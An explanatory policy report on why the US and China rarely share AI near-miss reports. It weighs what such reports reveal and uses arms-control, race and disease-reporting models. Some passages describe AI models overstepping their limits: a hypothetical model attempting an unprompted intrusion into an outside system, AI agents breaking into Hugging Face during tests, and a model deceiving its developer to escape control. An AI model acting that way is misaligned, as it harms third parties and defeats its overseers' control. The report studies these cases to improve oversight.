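# Reporting AI near-misses to rival states: why governments and developers stay silent, and what could change that

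## What is an AI near-miss, and who would report it to whom?

An AI near-miss is an event in which an AI system came close to causing serious harm, or to doing something that states or developers have declared unacceptable, but did not. The aviation and nuclear power industries have collected reports of such events for decades, because near-misses are far more common than accidents and often have the same causes. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, hold most of the knowledge about AI near-misses. The leading ones work in the United States and China, which are rivals. A near-miss report from one country to the other could help the recipient avoid the same accident, but it could also reveal what the sender's models can do and where the sender's defences are weak. This transparency-security trade-off became a practical problem in September 2026, when Washington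 and Beijing agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

### Red lines, incidents and near-misses

A red line is a behaviour or use of AI that states or developers have declared unacceptable, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. An incident is an event in which the harm or breach occurred. Anyone can look up a red line in the text that declares it, and an investigator can examine the damage or breach from an incident. A near-miss involves neither harm nor a breach, so someone has to judge how close it came to either, and two people with the same facts can judge differently.

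In spring 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, an American military analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the manifest of a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons program, and the analyst sent the finding up the chain of command as a standard intelligence report. Aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were getting ready when officials read the report more closely, found the error and halted the operation, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. The story rests on unnamed sources who spoke to CNN. They said the false report "almost started a war", according to *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The Maritime Executive described an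 error that officials caught in time as "merely a misuse of resources".

The event came very close to an armed boarding if closeness is measured in hours, but less close if it is measured in remaining checks, because a review found the mistake before anyone acted on the water. Both readings fit the facts. The US military is best placed to say which is right, but it also has the most to lose from the answer. The public learned of the event months later, from CNN on 18 September 2026. Neither the Pentagon nor the command concerned had made an official statement when Hindustan Times relayed the story in *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*.

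The other borderline case comes from a test of reporting rules. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, ran ten cases through eight criteria that sort events into "escalate" (international coordination required), "alert" (information sharing or support warranted) and "discard" (no international response needed). In one case, a platform for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, had left a database exposed. The harm that occurred scored two or three on a five-level scale, while the harm an attacker could have done scored four (severe) or five (catastrophic). The difference between those scores is an estimate of harm that did not occur. The criteria classed this case as an "alert" but discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, even though the study labels that plot a near-miss.

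### The case of Developer A

A hypothetical case illustrates the difficulty without disputes over fact. Developer A, a frontier developer, is testing a model before release when the model begins, without being asked, to break into a computer system outside the company. A monitor (software that watches the model's actions) stops the attempt before the model gets in, and nobody is harmed. Developer A's own rules forbid such intrusions, so a successful break-in would have crossed a red line.

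Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, describe four levels that can be used to classify the event. The lowest is a hazard, a flaw in the system itself, which here is the model's tendency to break into computers while it pursues a task. The hazard becomes a situation once the system meets an environment where the flaw can matter, such as a test with a route to the outside. The next level is a near-miss, and the highest is a harm event. Wei and Heim call both of these incidents because their working definition covers events that caused or could have caused harm. This report uses "incident" only for events that caused harm, so Developer A has had a near-miss but no incident.

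Wei and Heim have a good reason for the wide definition. In one hospital study they cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Another estimate is that near-misses occur up to 300 times as often as harm events. If AI resembles medicine in this respect, which nobody has yet measured, a system that counts only harm will miss most of what there is to learn. But "could have caused harm" has no natural limit, and Wei and Heim say their definition is not ready for practical use.

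*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a way to decide in advance what counts as an incident. Before releasing a model, its developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model poses no unacceptable risk to national security. One claim might be that the model cannot help a person without cyber expertise to attack critical infrastructure. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in the case, whether or not it did harm. If the developer found someone using the model for guidance on attacking an electricity substation, that would weaken the claim, and the developer would have 24 hours to notify a government agency.

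Ortega criticizes the phrase "could plausibly lead to", which the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, uses to define an AI hazard. He imagines a response team that learns its model will be used to strengthen an attack on a water treatment plant. With no expert on water systems on call, the team cannot judge what is plausible, but it can check a list of claims that it wrote in advance. This is faster, but the team must still decide whether an event "weakens" a claim, and the proposal sets no standard of evidence for that. It also gives developers a reason to claim as little as possible. Ortega admits both problems, and suggests that the agency address the second by reviewing each case before release. The proposal covers only publicly deployed systems, so it excludes Developer A's test, although Ortega notes that a developer could in principle write such a case earlier, for internal use.

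Ortega mentions a simpler rule from nuclear regulation. American plant operators must report any event that sets off the reactor protection system. They don't need to estimate how close the reactor came to an accident, because the safeguard's activation is enough to require a report. Under a similar rule for AI, developers would report any case in which a monitor had to stop the model, and Developer A could tell within minutes that its case qualified. Such a rule would also produce many trivial reports unless it specified which kinds of action count.

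Most official definitions are narrower than either proposal. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares them and lists the boundary between an incident and a near-miss as an unsolved problem. The definitions from the OECD and the European Union's AI Act require harm. California's law on frontier models mostly does too, but it makes an exception when a model deceives its developer to escape control, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written largely by Chinese institutions with foreign contributors, also defines an AI incident by its consequences. The table applies each definition to Developer A.

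| Definition | What it covers | Developer A's near-miss |
|---|---|---|
| OECD; World Internet Conference | Events that led to harm | Outside |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Death, serious harm, or comparable damage to infrastructure or rights | Outside |
| California, "critical safety incident" | Mostly harm, plus deception of the developer that raises catastrophic risk | Outside, unless the model deceived its developer |
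| AI Incident Database (a public collection) | Alleged harm or near harm | Inside, if anyone submits it |
| Wei and Heim | Events that did or could have caused harm | Inside |
| Ortega | Events that weaken a claim about a deployed system | Outside |

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) distinguishes between safety, which protects outsiders from the AI system, and security, which protects the system from malicious outsiders. Developer A's event is a safety matter by this definition. But it would have looked like an ordinary cyberattack to the owner of the outside system, and a foreign owner might well have suspected a foreign government.

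### Three steps to a rival

A rival state will learn of the event through official channels only if staff report it to the developer, the developer reports it to its own government, and that government tells the rival. The report can stop at any of these steps.

Someone inside Developer A has to decide that a blocked intrusion is worth reporting. Monitors generate large numbers of alerts, and an engineer can reasonably treat this one as proof that the monitor works. Reporting still depends partly on people even when monitoring is automated. In a study of cloud services for generative AI that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Wei and Heim find that fear of identification and reprisal is a main reason individuals do not report, and that this fear persists even when the reporting system is anonymous.

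The developer then decides whether to tell its government. Where the law covers only events that cause harm, as most of the definitions above do, Developer A may say nothing without breaking any rule. Competition also discourages reporting, since a report could reach regulators, customers or other developers. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a developer has a reporting procedure. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) recorded "No information found" for OpenAI's framework for reporting serious incidents. The World Internet Conference examined public evidence from 24 countries, including the United States and China, up to the end of August 2026. It found relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses in only six.

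Last, the government decides whether to tell its rival. The same survey found stable arrangements for cross-border notification, case sharing and joint exercises in seven of the 24 countries. That figure covers exchange with anyone, including allies, so it is weak evidence about exchange with rivals. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on a threshold for telling each other.

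### Two side routes

Developer A can also describe the event publicly in a blog post or in the model's system card, which covers the model's capabilities, test results and safeguards. Publication bypasses both governments and reaches the rival on the same day as everyone else, but the developer chooses the wording and the date. Public incident databases are a poor substitute because they depend on news coverage and public submissions, and a blocked intrusion in a private test produces neither unless someone discloses it.

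Developer A can also tell other developers. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", which include offensive cyber capabilities and model autonomy. Developer A's near-miss seems to qualify. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security purposes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) says that the first year led to concrete improvements at member firms, but it gives no examples, and outsiders have had little evidence with which to check the claim. No Chinese company is a member, so this route does not reach the Chinese government.

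### Sharing, reporting, response and notification

The same paper distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange of safety lessons in several directions, which is usually voluntary and depends heavily on trust. Incident reporting is sending a formal message to a designated authority after an event that meets set criteria, and is usually required by law. Incident response is containing the damage and recovering from it in real time.

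The distinction affects what people are willing to say. The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies will limit what they share if taking part in a sharing forum can trigger a legal duty to report. It therefore places near-misses mainly under voluntary sharing and wants mandatory reporting kept for clearly defined, more serious events. Its members are the companies that would bear a wider duty, which is a reason for some caution about its advice. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) uses "incident reporting" more broadly, to cover the formal sharing of breaches, near-misses and threat intelligence.

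The usual word between states is notification, a prompt, factual message that an event has happened. It commits the sender to little beyond that fact. The other three terms do not suit two rival governments very well. Reporting implies an authority above the reporter, and neither Washington nor Beijing accepts the other as one. Sharing requires a steady flow of lessons and more trust than the two have. Joint response would bring each government's officials into the other's emergencies. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington had proposed a "notification system" for AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. After the ship case, Shen Yi of Fudan University described to Global Times a similarly narrow form of cooperation that need not involve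 core algorithms, military models or sensitive data.

Notification works best when the event is beyond dispute. Under the World Health Organization's rules, a government must notify the organization of even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues borrow this idea for AI and propose a short list of events that would require escalation before any harm is confirmed. They justify it by three conditions: little time to intervene, a high probability of severe and irreversible harm if nobody acts, and no single party able to see both the danger and its result. Developer A's near-miss does not fit these conditions well, because the monitor has already ended the attempt and Developer A can see the whole event in its own logs. By these conditions, Developer A has a lesson to share but no emergency to report, and sharing lessons requires more trust than emergency notification.

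## What does a near-miss report give away?

Developer A could describe its near-miss in one sentence or in fifty pages. The longer account would be more useful to a rival country's engineers, but also to its intelligence service. A report can reveal five things: what the model can do, where the developer's defences are weak, how well the developer monitors its models, that a program exists, and how far along that program is.

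### Five kinds of disclosure

A 2026 incident provides examples of all five. In July, OpenAI models broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests. OpenAI disclosed some details at a security conference on 5 August and published a 37-page technical report on 26 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

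A near-miss report gives rivals evidence of what a model can do. If Developer A writes that its model tried to break into an outside computer and nearly managed it, a rival learns that a model can get that far. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, warns that leaked test results can steer competitors toward research they had not thought promising. A rival could also use the report to strengthen its own networks before the model comes out.

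Information about weak defences is most useful to a thief or a saboteur. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, has the model. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states in a heading that the guardrails OpenAI uses in production would have identified the behaviour as unsafe. A foreign intelligence service could infer that OpenAI's research systems had less protection than its commercial ones, and target the research systems.

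A company with strong defences may still be slow to notice an intruder. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agent behaviour that led to the breach had emerged more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026). From this, a rival can estimate how long unusual activity could go unnoticed inside OpenAI, though the estimate loses value as the company improves its monitoring.

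The other two kinds of disclosure concern the program itself. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that the company had kept internal, and describes that model as comparable in scale to its GPT-5.6 Sol. Disclosing the internal model confirms that a program exists, so a rival can spy on it or start a similar one. Disclosing the model's scale indicates how far along the program is, which helps the rival decide how urgently to respond.

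That response could be violent. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) examines a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who expect states to sabotage any rival project that seems close to AI dominance. The commentary warns that a government could mistake ordinary activity for a breakthrough and attack without cause. If states behaved this way, even an accurate report about an advanced model would carry some risk for its sender.

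Several reports together can disclose more than any one of them. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs to each other. Daley points out that a sequence of harmless-looking records could reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments, especially if an analyst combined them with data on power use, hiring and supply chains. The recipient can also store the records and analyse them again with better tools. Near-miss reports would have the same problem if one developer filed many of them.

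### Developer A's report, field by field

Suppose Developer A fills in a form with seven fields. The table compares how useful each field would be to a rival's safety engineers with how much disclosing it would harm Developer A. The ratings are judgements and assume that the report is honest and the model is unreleased.

| Field | What it discloses | Safety value to the rival | Cost to Developer A |
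|---|---|---|---|
| Date | The pace of the program, once there are several reports | Low | Low alone, moderate in a series |
| Model | That the program exists and how far along it is | Low to moderate: helps the rival judge whether its own models are similar | High before release, low afterwards |
| Task attempted | Capability | High: the rival knows what to test for | Moderate, or low if the field gives only the type of task |
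| How far it got | Capability and weak defences | Moderate: shows how urgent the problem is | High |
| Method of detection | Quality of monitoring | Moderate: shows what kind of monitor works | High in detail, low in outline |
| Cause | Weak defences, or a fault in training | High: the rival can look for the same fault | High until Developer A fixes it, lower afterwards |
| Remedy | Past weaknesses, indirectly | High: the rival can copy it | Low in outline |

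Most of the lesson is in the task, the cause and the remedy, all of which Developer A can describe in general terms. It might write that a model under test tried, without instruction, to break into an outside computer while working on an ordinary programming task; that the test environment had an unintended route to the internet; and that the developer has closed the route and now looks for others before every test. An engineer at a rival company could act on this the same day, even though it omits the model's name, the date, the target, the steps the model took and the design of the monitor.

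A report has to be somewhat specific to be useful. A developer could send a rival the advice "improve your monitoring" without risk, because it contains almost no information. The table of contents of OpenAI's technical report lists the company's remedies a little more precisely: network and access protections across its research systems, confined execution, regular automated security testing, and monitoring of the models' written reasoning. A rival's engineers could start from that list, but it also shows which protections OpenAI thought it needed to strengthen in August.

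A state can sometimes share a remedy without revealing sensitive details of the system it protects. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The early devices were simple enough to explain without compromising sensitive information about American weapons, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025). The United States benefited too, since an accidental Soviet launch would have threatened Americans.

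Developer A can also make a report less damaging to itself by waiting until it has fixed the flaw, but its rival may have the same flaw in the meantime. Or it can limit the period the report covers. According to Fortune, OpenAI asked two independent research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July in the Hugging Face incident. Their 91-page analysis therefore gives no independent check on OpenAI's account of May and June, when the behaviour first appeared.

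### The transparency-security trade-off in arms control

The same conflict arises in arms control. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states often refuse inspections because inspectors would see more than whether the state is complying with an agreed limit. This helps explain why rivals keep arming even when a limit would save both of them money. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret, which they find incomplete because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors in.

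Their model has one state that might arm secretly and another that wants to detect it. An agreement must meet two requirements. Under the transparency requirement, monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating. Under the security requirement, it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better to attack, or to build up its own forces, than to keep the agreement. Let t be the probability that monitoring detects secret arming. Call the lowest value that deters cheating t_min, and the highest value that is still safe for the monitored state t_max. If spies and satellites cannot reach t_min without the monitored state's help, an agreement is possible only when

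t_min ≤ t_max

The minimum rises if the monitored state could arm quickly or would gain a lot by doing so. The maximum falls if military secrets are close to what the inspectors need to see, which Coe and Vaynman call being "colocated". If monitoring revealed nothing else of military value, some agreement would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

Three of their cases resemble Developer A's problem. In one, the British Admiralty objected to inspections in 1932 because some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, a shortage Britain could accept only while other countries did not know about it. Developer A is in a similar position if its network has a security hole it has not yet closed.

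Iraq obstructed inspections of presidential palaces and of the security office that protected Saddam Hussein, although it had suspended its weapons programs by 1996. It feared that the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow the government. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. A near-miss report with several blank fields could be misread in the same way. The sender might leave out the model's name to protect a commercial secret, and the recipient might conclude that the model is military.

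The third case ended in agreement. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realized that it could not accept such inspections at its own sites. Negotiators later settled on narrower inspections. At one production plant, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the technical details of other missiles. Similarly, the general version of Developer A's report contains the lesson but leaves out most of the surrounding detail.

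### Does the trade-off apply to software?

A near-miss report can give away sensitive information, but this problem is usually milder for a safety lesson than for an arms agreement. Coe and Vaynman count voluntary reports as a form of monitoring and note that they may allow unintended inferences. But an arms inspector has to establish that a state is keeping a promise, whereas a safety engineer can test a lesson without trusting the sender. If Developer A warns of hidden internet routes in test environments, a rival can check its own environments. The sender therefore needs to reveal little.

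A report has to give away more if it is also meant to reassure. Suppose the computer that Developer A's model tried to enter was in China, and Beijing suspected American espionage. A general account would not settle the matter, so Beijing would want logs that showed who gave the model its instructions and what it did. Those logs would contain most of the sensitive fields in the table.

Software also makes it harder to share a lesson without revealing a secret. If developers in both countries use the same program, a precise description of a flaw helps the recipient repair its own copy and attack the sender's. But a developer can often fix a flaw in days, much faster than Britain could have refilled its depots. Information about a model's capabilities stays useful to a rival for longer, because the rival still knows what the model can do after the flaw is fixed.

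A report about a civilian product also gives some information about military potential, because, as *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) observes, almost all technology has both civilian and military uses. In Daley's summary, the paper compares missile silos, which are easy to tell apart from civilian buildings, with biotechnology, where the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. A frontier model is more like the fermenter, since the skill that Developer A's model showed in a commercial test could also serve an army's hackers.

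Daley wants any monitoring system to have "filterability", meaning that the monitored side can verify what the other side collected, kept and passed on. A written report largely meets this standard, since the sender chooses every word. But the sender can't control what the recipient infers by combining the report with other intelligence. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) raises the same difficulty about satellites and AI, which can help a state spy as well as monitor an agreement.

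### How two papers rank what governments can share

Thurnherr sorts the information that the British and American AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, might share with an international network of similar institutes. She asks whether the information is proprietary or sensitive, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or harm national security. The answers produce three tiers:

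- Information to share by default ("No Brainers"): definitions of an AI incident, standards for testing and risk management, testing software, and lessons about running an institute.
- Information to consider case by case (the "Gray Area"): early safety research, capability forecasts, detailed testing methods, and test results shared after a model's release.
- Information to withhold from the network for now ("High Trust"): detailed reports of cyber incidents at frontier developers, test results shared before release, access to unreleased models, and model weights.

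Developer A's full report belongs in the most restricted tier because it combines a pre-release test result with details of the company's security. After the model's release, the test result would move to the middle tier. Thurnherr also says that less detailed cyber reports might be shareable. But her ranking may be too permissive for reports sent directly to rivals, since she considers competing states as parties that might obtain the information through a leak, not as its intended recipients.

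Bucknall and colleagues consider rivals specifically, rating four areas of technical work against four risks: advancing AI capabilities worldwide, helping the rival advance faster, exposing other sensitive information, and giving the rival an opportunity to do harm. They rate protocols, which include standards for reporting AI incidents, "minimal" on all four risks, the lowest rating. They rate methods for verifying claims about AI systems minimal on the first two risks and "minimal/moderate" on the others. Shared infrastructure and model evaluations are rated minimal/moderate or moderate on every risk. Evaluations call for caution partly because the techniques for testing a dangerous capability can also help a developer draw it out of a model.

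Both papers therefore put the rules for reporting among the safest things to share. Two governments could agree on a definition of a near-miss and a blank form without disclosing anything about their models. A completed form is riskier to share, and neither paper rates the risk of each field. The papers' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Thurnherr co-wrote the second one and both rely on judgement rather than on measured harm from past disclosures.

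### What if the rival already knows?

A sceptic could reply that Developer A is protecting very little. The 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers describes security at even the largest American laboratories as "shockingly lax" and says China has benefited from it. Developers also publish system cards and release models that anyone can test. If Chinese models are only slightly behind American ones, Chinese developers will soon discover the same capabilities and perhaps have the same accidents.

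This objection is strongest for capability, where its force depends on how far behind the rival is. If the rival is six months behind in the relevant skill and the report arrives two months after the event, the rival gets about four months' notice of something it would have discovered anyway. If it is only two months behind, it gets none. Developer A's near-miss involved an unreleased model, and the Hugging Face incident also came mainly from an internal one, so the relevant gap is between the two sides' best internal models rather than their released ones. Outsiders cannot measure that gap directly.

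A small gap between rivals' models does less to reduce the risk of revealing weak defences or poor monitoring. A rival with equally good models has less reason to steal Developer A's, but it could still use a hole in the network to sabotage the company or read its plans.

Espionage is also less reliable than the objection assumes. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, as did many leading AI developers. AI Frontiers' commentary offers the judgement that Chinese laboratories are probably harder to infiltrate than American ones, although Chinese companies' open models reveal a good deal. If that is right, Washington would often learn more from a Chinese near-miss report than Beijing would from an American one, and China would give up more by taking part. The commentary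 also cites signs in 2025 that American laboratories were improving their security.

An official report helps even a well-informed rival by confirming what its spies have claimed. The sceptic is mostly right about a released model with a repaired flaw, because outsiders can examine the model themselves. Developer A's model is unreleased, so naming it could still do the company considerable harm.

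## When does it pay a state to stay silent?

Suppose Developer A has told its own government about the near-miss, and officials must decide whether to warn the rival. A warning could prevent an accident that would also harm their own country. It would protect them from being accused of concealment if the rival found out later. But it would also reveal some information about capabilities and weaknesses, and admitting the event could hurt the government politically.

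### A single near-miss

A state that considers only its own interests reports if

(cut in accident risk × its own loss) + (chance of discovery × penalty for concealment) > capability leaked + weakness exposed + political cost

The cut in accident risk is the amount by which the report lowers the probability of an accident in the rival country that also harms the sender. Suppose this is 0.001, and such an accident would cost the sender 1,000 units. The rival has a 0.3 chance of discovering a hidden near-miss, and the penalty for concealment is 4. The benefit of reporting is then

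0.001 × 1000 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.2

If the sender loses 1.5 from the leaked capability, 0.5 from the exposed weakness and 1 from the political embarrassment, its total loss is 3 and it stays silent. The rival would also gain from avoiding the accident, but the sender has no reason to count that gain.

These invented numbers illustrate what could change the decision. If the state can describe the event so that the loss from the capability leak is only 0.3, the total loss falls to 1.8 and the state reports. The general version of Developer A's report is meant to do this by leaving out the model's name and the steps the model took. The state would also report if the chance of discovery were above 0.5, but while it controls its own wording, it has little reason to make itself easier to catch.

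The estimate of accident risk is the weakest part of the calculation, because nobody can measure a probability of one in a thousand for an accident that has never happened. If the true probability is two in a thousand, the benefit rises to 3.2 and the state should report even the detailed version. Two honest advisers could easily differ by that much, and an official who prefers silence can choose the lower estimate.

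The formula also slightly overestimates the loss from reporting. A rival that discovers a hidden near-miss learns some of what the report would have revealed. If the rival learns everything in the report this way, the sender can expect to lose 30% of the 2 units of sensitive information even if it stays silent. The extra loss from reporting is then 2.4 instead of 3, which is still more than 2.2.

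### Repeated near-misses

Two states that expect more near-misses have another reason to report, because each wants the other's future reports. Suppose each state has one near-miss in every round. Each gains b from the other's report and loses k by making its own. Each values the next round at d times the present one, where d is between 0 and 1. If one state hides a near-miss, the other finds out with probability m, and both then stop reporting for good.

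A state that reports gains b − k per round. From the next round onward, those gains are worth d(b − k)/(1 − d) today. Hiding a near-miss saves k now, but the state loses all the later gains with probability m. Reporting therefore lasts if

k ≤ m·d·(b − k)/(1 − d)

In the earlier example, the sender lost 3 by reporting but made its own country safer by 1, so k is 2. If b is 3 and d is 0.9, the future gains are worth 0.9 × 1 / 0.1 = 9, and m must be at least 2/9, or about 0.22. The state that stayed silent in the single case, with a 0.3 chance of discovery, would now report, because it would lose 9 instead of 4 if caught.

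This result depends heavily on patience. If d falls to 0.8, m must be at least 0.5 to sustain reporting. If d is below two-thirds, it pays a state to stay silent even when discovery is certain. d is low when officials expect the next government to abandon the arrangement or think one side will soon win the AI race.

The result also depends on the punishment being harsh. If discovery leads only to a five-round suspension, m must be about 0.54. Rivals might still prefer a suspension, since they will sometimes accuse each other wrongly. A less revealing report helps much more. If the capability leak is 0.3, k falls to 0.8 and m needs to be only about 0.04, provided the rival still learns as much from the report.

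For near-misses, m may well be below 0.22. An accident has victims or visible damage, but the evidence of Developer A's near-miss is mostly in the company's own logs. A rival could learn of it from a spy, a talkative employee or the owner of the outside computer, if the attempt left a trace there, but it can't rely on any of these. The rival also can't tell a month with a hidden near-miss from a month without one, so it doesn't know when to look. The Hugging Face break-in was different because the victim was another company, with its own records and reasons to speak.

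### When does knowing more about a rival raise the risk?

Both calculations treat leaked capability as a loss to the sender. But learning about the sender's capability can also affect how carefully a rival develops its own models, and therefore the risk to both countries.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, another team's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, differences in capability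 affect who wins more than differences in safety do.

Each team chooses the safety level that is best for itself, given what the others do. For two teams, the model's formulas give the following probabilities of disaster:

| Conditions | Neither team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill matters a lot, high enmity (μ = 2, e = 1) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
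| Skill matters little, moderate enmity (μ = 0.5, e = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The safest case is complete ignorance, in which a team does not know even its own capability. This has little practical use because developers test their own models. A government's real choice is between the last two columns, and which is better depends on the conditions.

A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners on safety when it is weak, so the winner is likely to have done so only if both teams are weak, which is rare when capabilities vary widely. Once both capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners whenever the other team is close behind, which can happen even when the leader is very strong.

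Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, turn this into a race between two states and add luck, so a higher score makes victory more likely but doesn't guarantee it. They use "decisiveness" to mean how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning. A weak state can win by luck when decisiveness is low, but the slightest lead settles the race when it is very high. A disaster harms both states equally.

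Risk mostly rises with decisiveness, because cutting corners then raises the chance of winning by more. When capabilities are public, states that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, since the weaker one has little hope of catching up, but states that learn they are close cut safety sharply. In a simulation with high enmity, making capabilities public reduces risk while decisiveness is below about 6 on the model's scale and increases it above that. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that both states take fewer precautions if the loser's tests can cause a disaster too. This assumption is realistic for AI, since Developer A's near-miss happened during testing.

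The paper illustrates the model with two Cold War cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had only four. Accurate and credible information might have prevented that race. In the space race, by contrast, such information sped up the competition. The launch of the satellite Sputnik in October 1957 publicly proved Soviet progress in a field where the two countries were close, and it led President Eisenhower to speed up an American satellite project he had been content to delay. These cases make the mechanism plausible but don't test it, because many other things also drove both races.

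More information about a rival's capability is most dangerous when the two sides are close, a small lead is likely to decide the race, and each side regards losing as almost as bad as a disaster. It is more likely to reduce risk when progress is unpredictable or one side is far behind. If Developer A's report showed a leading rival that Developer A had almost caught up, the rival might shorten its safety tests. If the rival had overestimated Developer A, the same report might reassure it.

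Nobody has measured how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest judging it by how sure scientists and officials are about progress. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942, American and British officials were much more certain that a bomb would work, and the United States spent heavily to get there first.

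Neither model includes the main benefit of a near-miss report. In both, a state can become safer only by performing worse in the race, but a developer that learns to check its test environments for hidden internet routes becomes safer while barely slowing its progress. The models also assume that what each side knows is fixed, and Emery-Xu and colleagues leave voluntary disclosure to future research. Their warning therefore applies to the parts of a report that reveal capability, and much less to the parts that describe the remedy.

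### Why silence is not always bad news

Disclosure theory predicts that hiding information will often fail. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that people with private information may reveal it voluntarily, because others will otherwise assume the worst.

Suppose five states have risk levels from 1 (safest) to 5, and outsiders treat every silent state as having the average risk of the silent group. That average starts at 3, so the states at levels 1 and 2 gain by proving their risk is lower. The average among the remaining states is now 4, so the state at level 3 does the same, followed by the state at level 4. Only the state at level 5 is still silent, so everyone can tell that it is the most dangerous. Economists call this process unravelling.

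Unravelling, in which safe states disclose and the silence of the others marks them as risky, works only if the safe states can prove that they are safe. Malani and Laxminarayan (2007), in *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*, point out that a country can easily fake negative disease tests. In their analysis, unravelling requires an audit by the World Health Organization (WHO) that credibly reveals a country's risk of an outbreak. AI developers have the same problem, because one that has had no near-misses could prove it only by opening its logs, which would expose far more than a report would.

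Outsiders also don't know whether a silent state has anything to report. Suppose a serious near-miss occurs in 20% of quarters and the state reports half of them. It will be silent in 90% of quarters, and will be hiding a near-miss in only one in nine of those. When no report arrives, a rival should therefore lower its estimate of the chance that a near-miss occurred from 20% to 11%. If the state never reports, its silence carries no information and the estimate stays at 20%.

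Frequent reports are just as hard to interpret. A developer with excellent monitoring may look more dangerous than a careless one because it catches and reports more near-misses. Silence becomes suspicious only when the rival has another reason to think an event occurred.

### What disease outbreaks show

Governments have long faced a similar choice with infectious disease. An early report helps other countries protect themselves, but they may respond by closing their borders to the country that reported. The international rules were meant to solve this with a bargain in which countries would report outbreaks early and others would limit restrictions on trade and travel. *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* traces the bargain to a series of sanitary conferences that began in 1851.

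Countries that reported outbreaks have often lost large sums in trade and travel. When Peru reported cholera in 1991, neighbouring countries banned its food products. Peru lost $790 million in food sales and tourism, far more than the epidemic cost it in health and productivity, according to Malani and Laxminarayan. In 1994 India had 693 suspected cases of plague and 56 deaths. Many countries restricted travel despite international recommendations, and India lost an estimated $2.3 billion in travel and trade, according to *Outbreak Related Travel Restrictions*.

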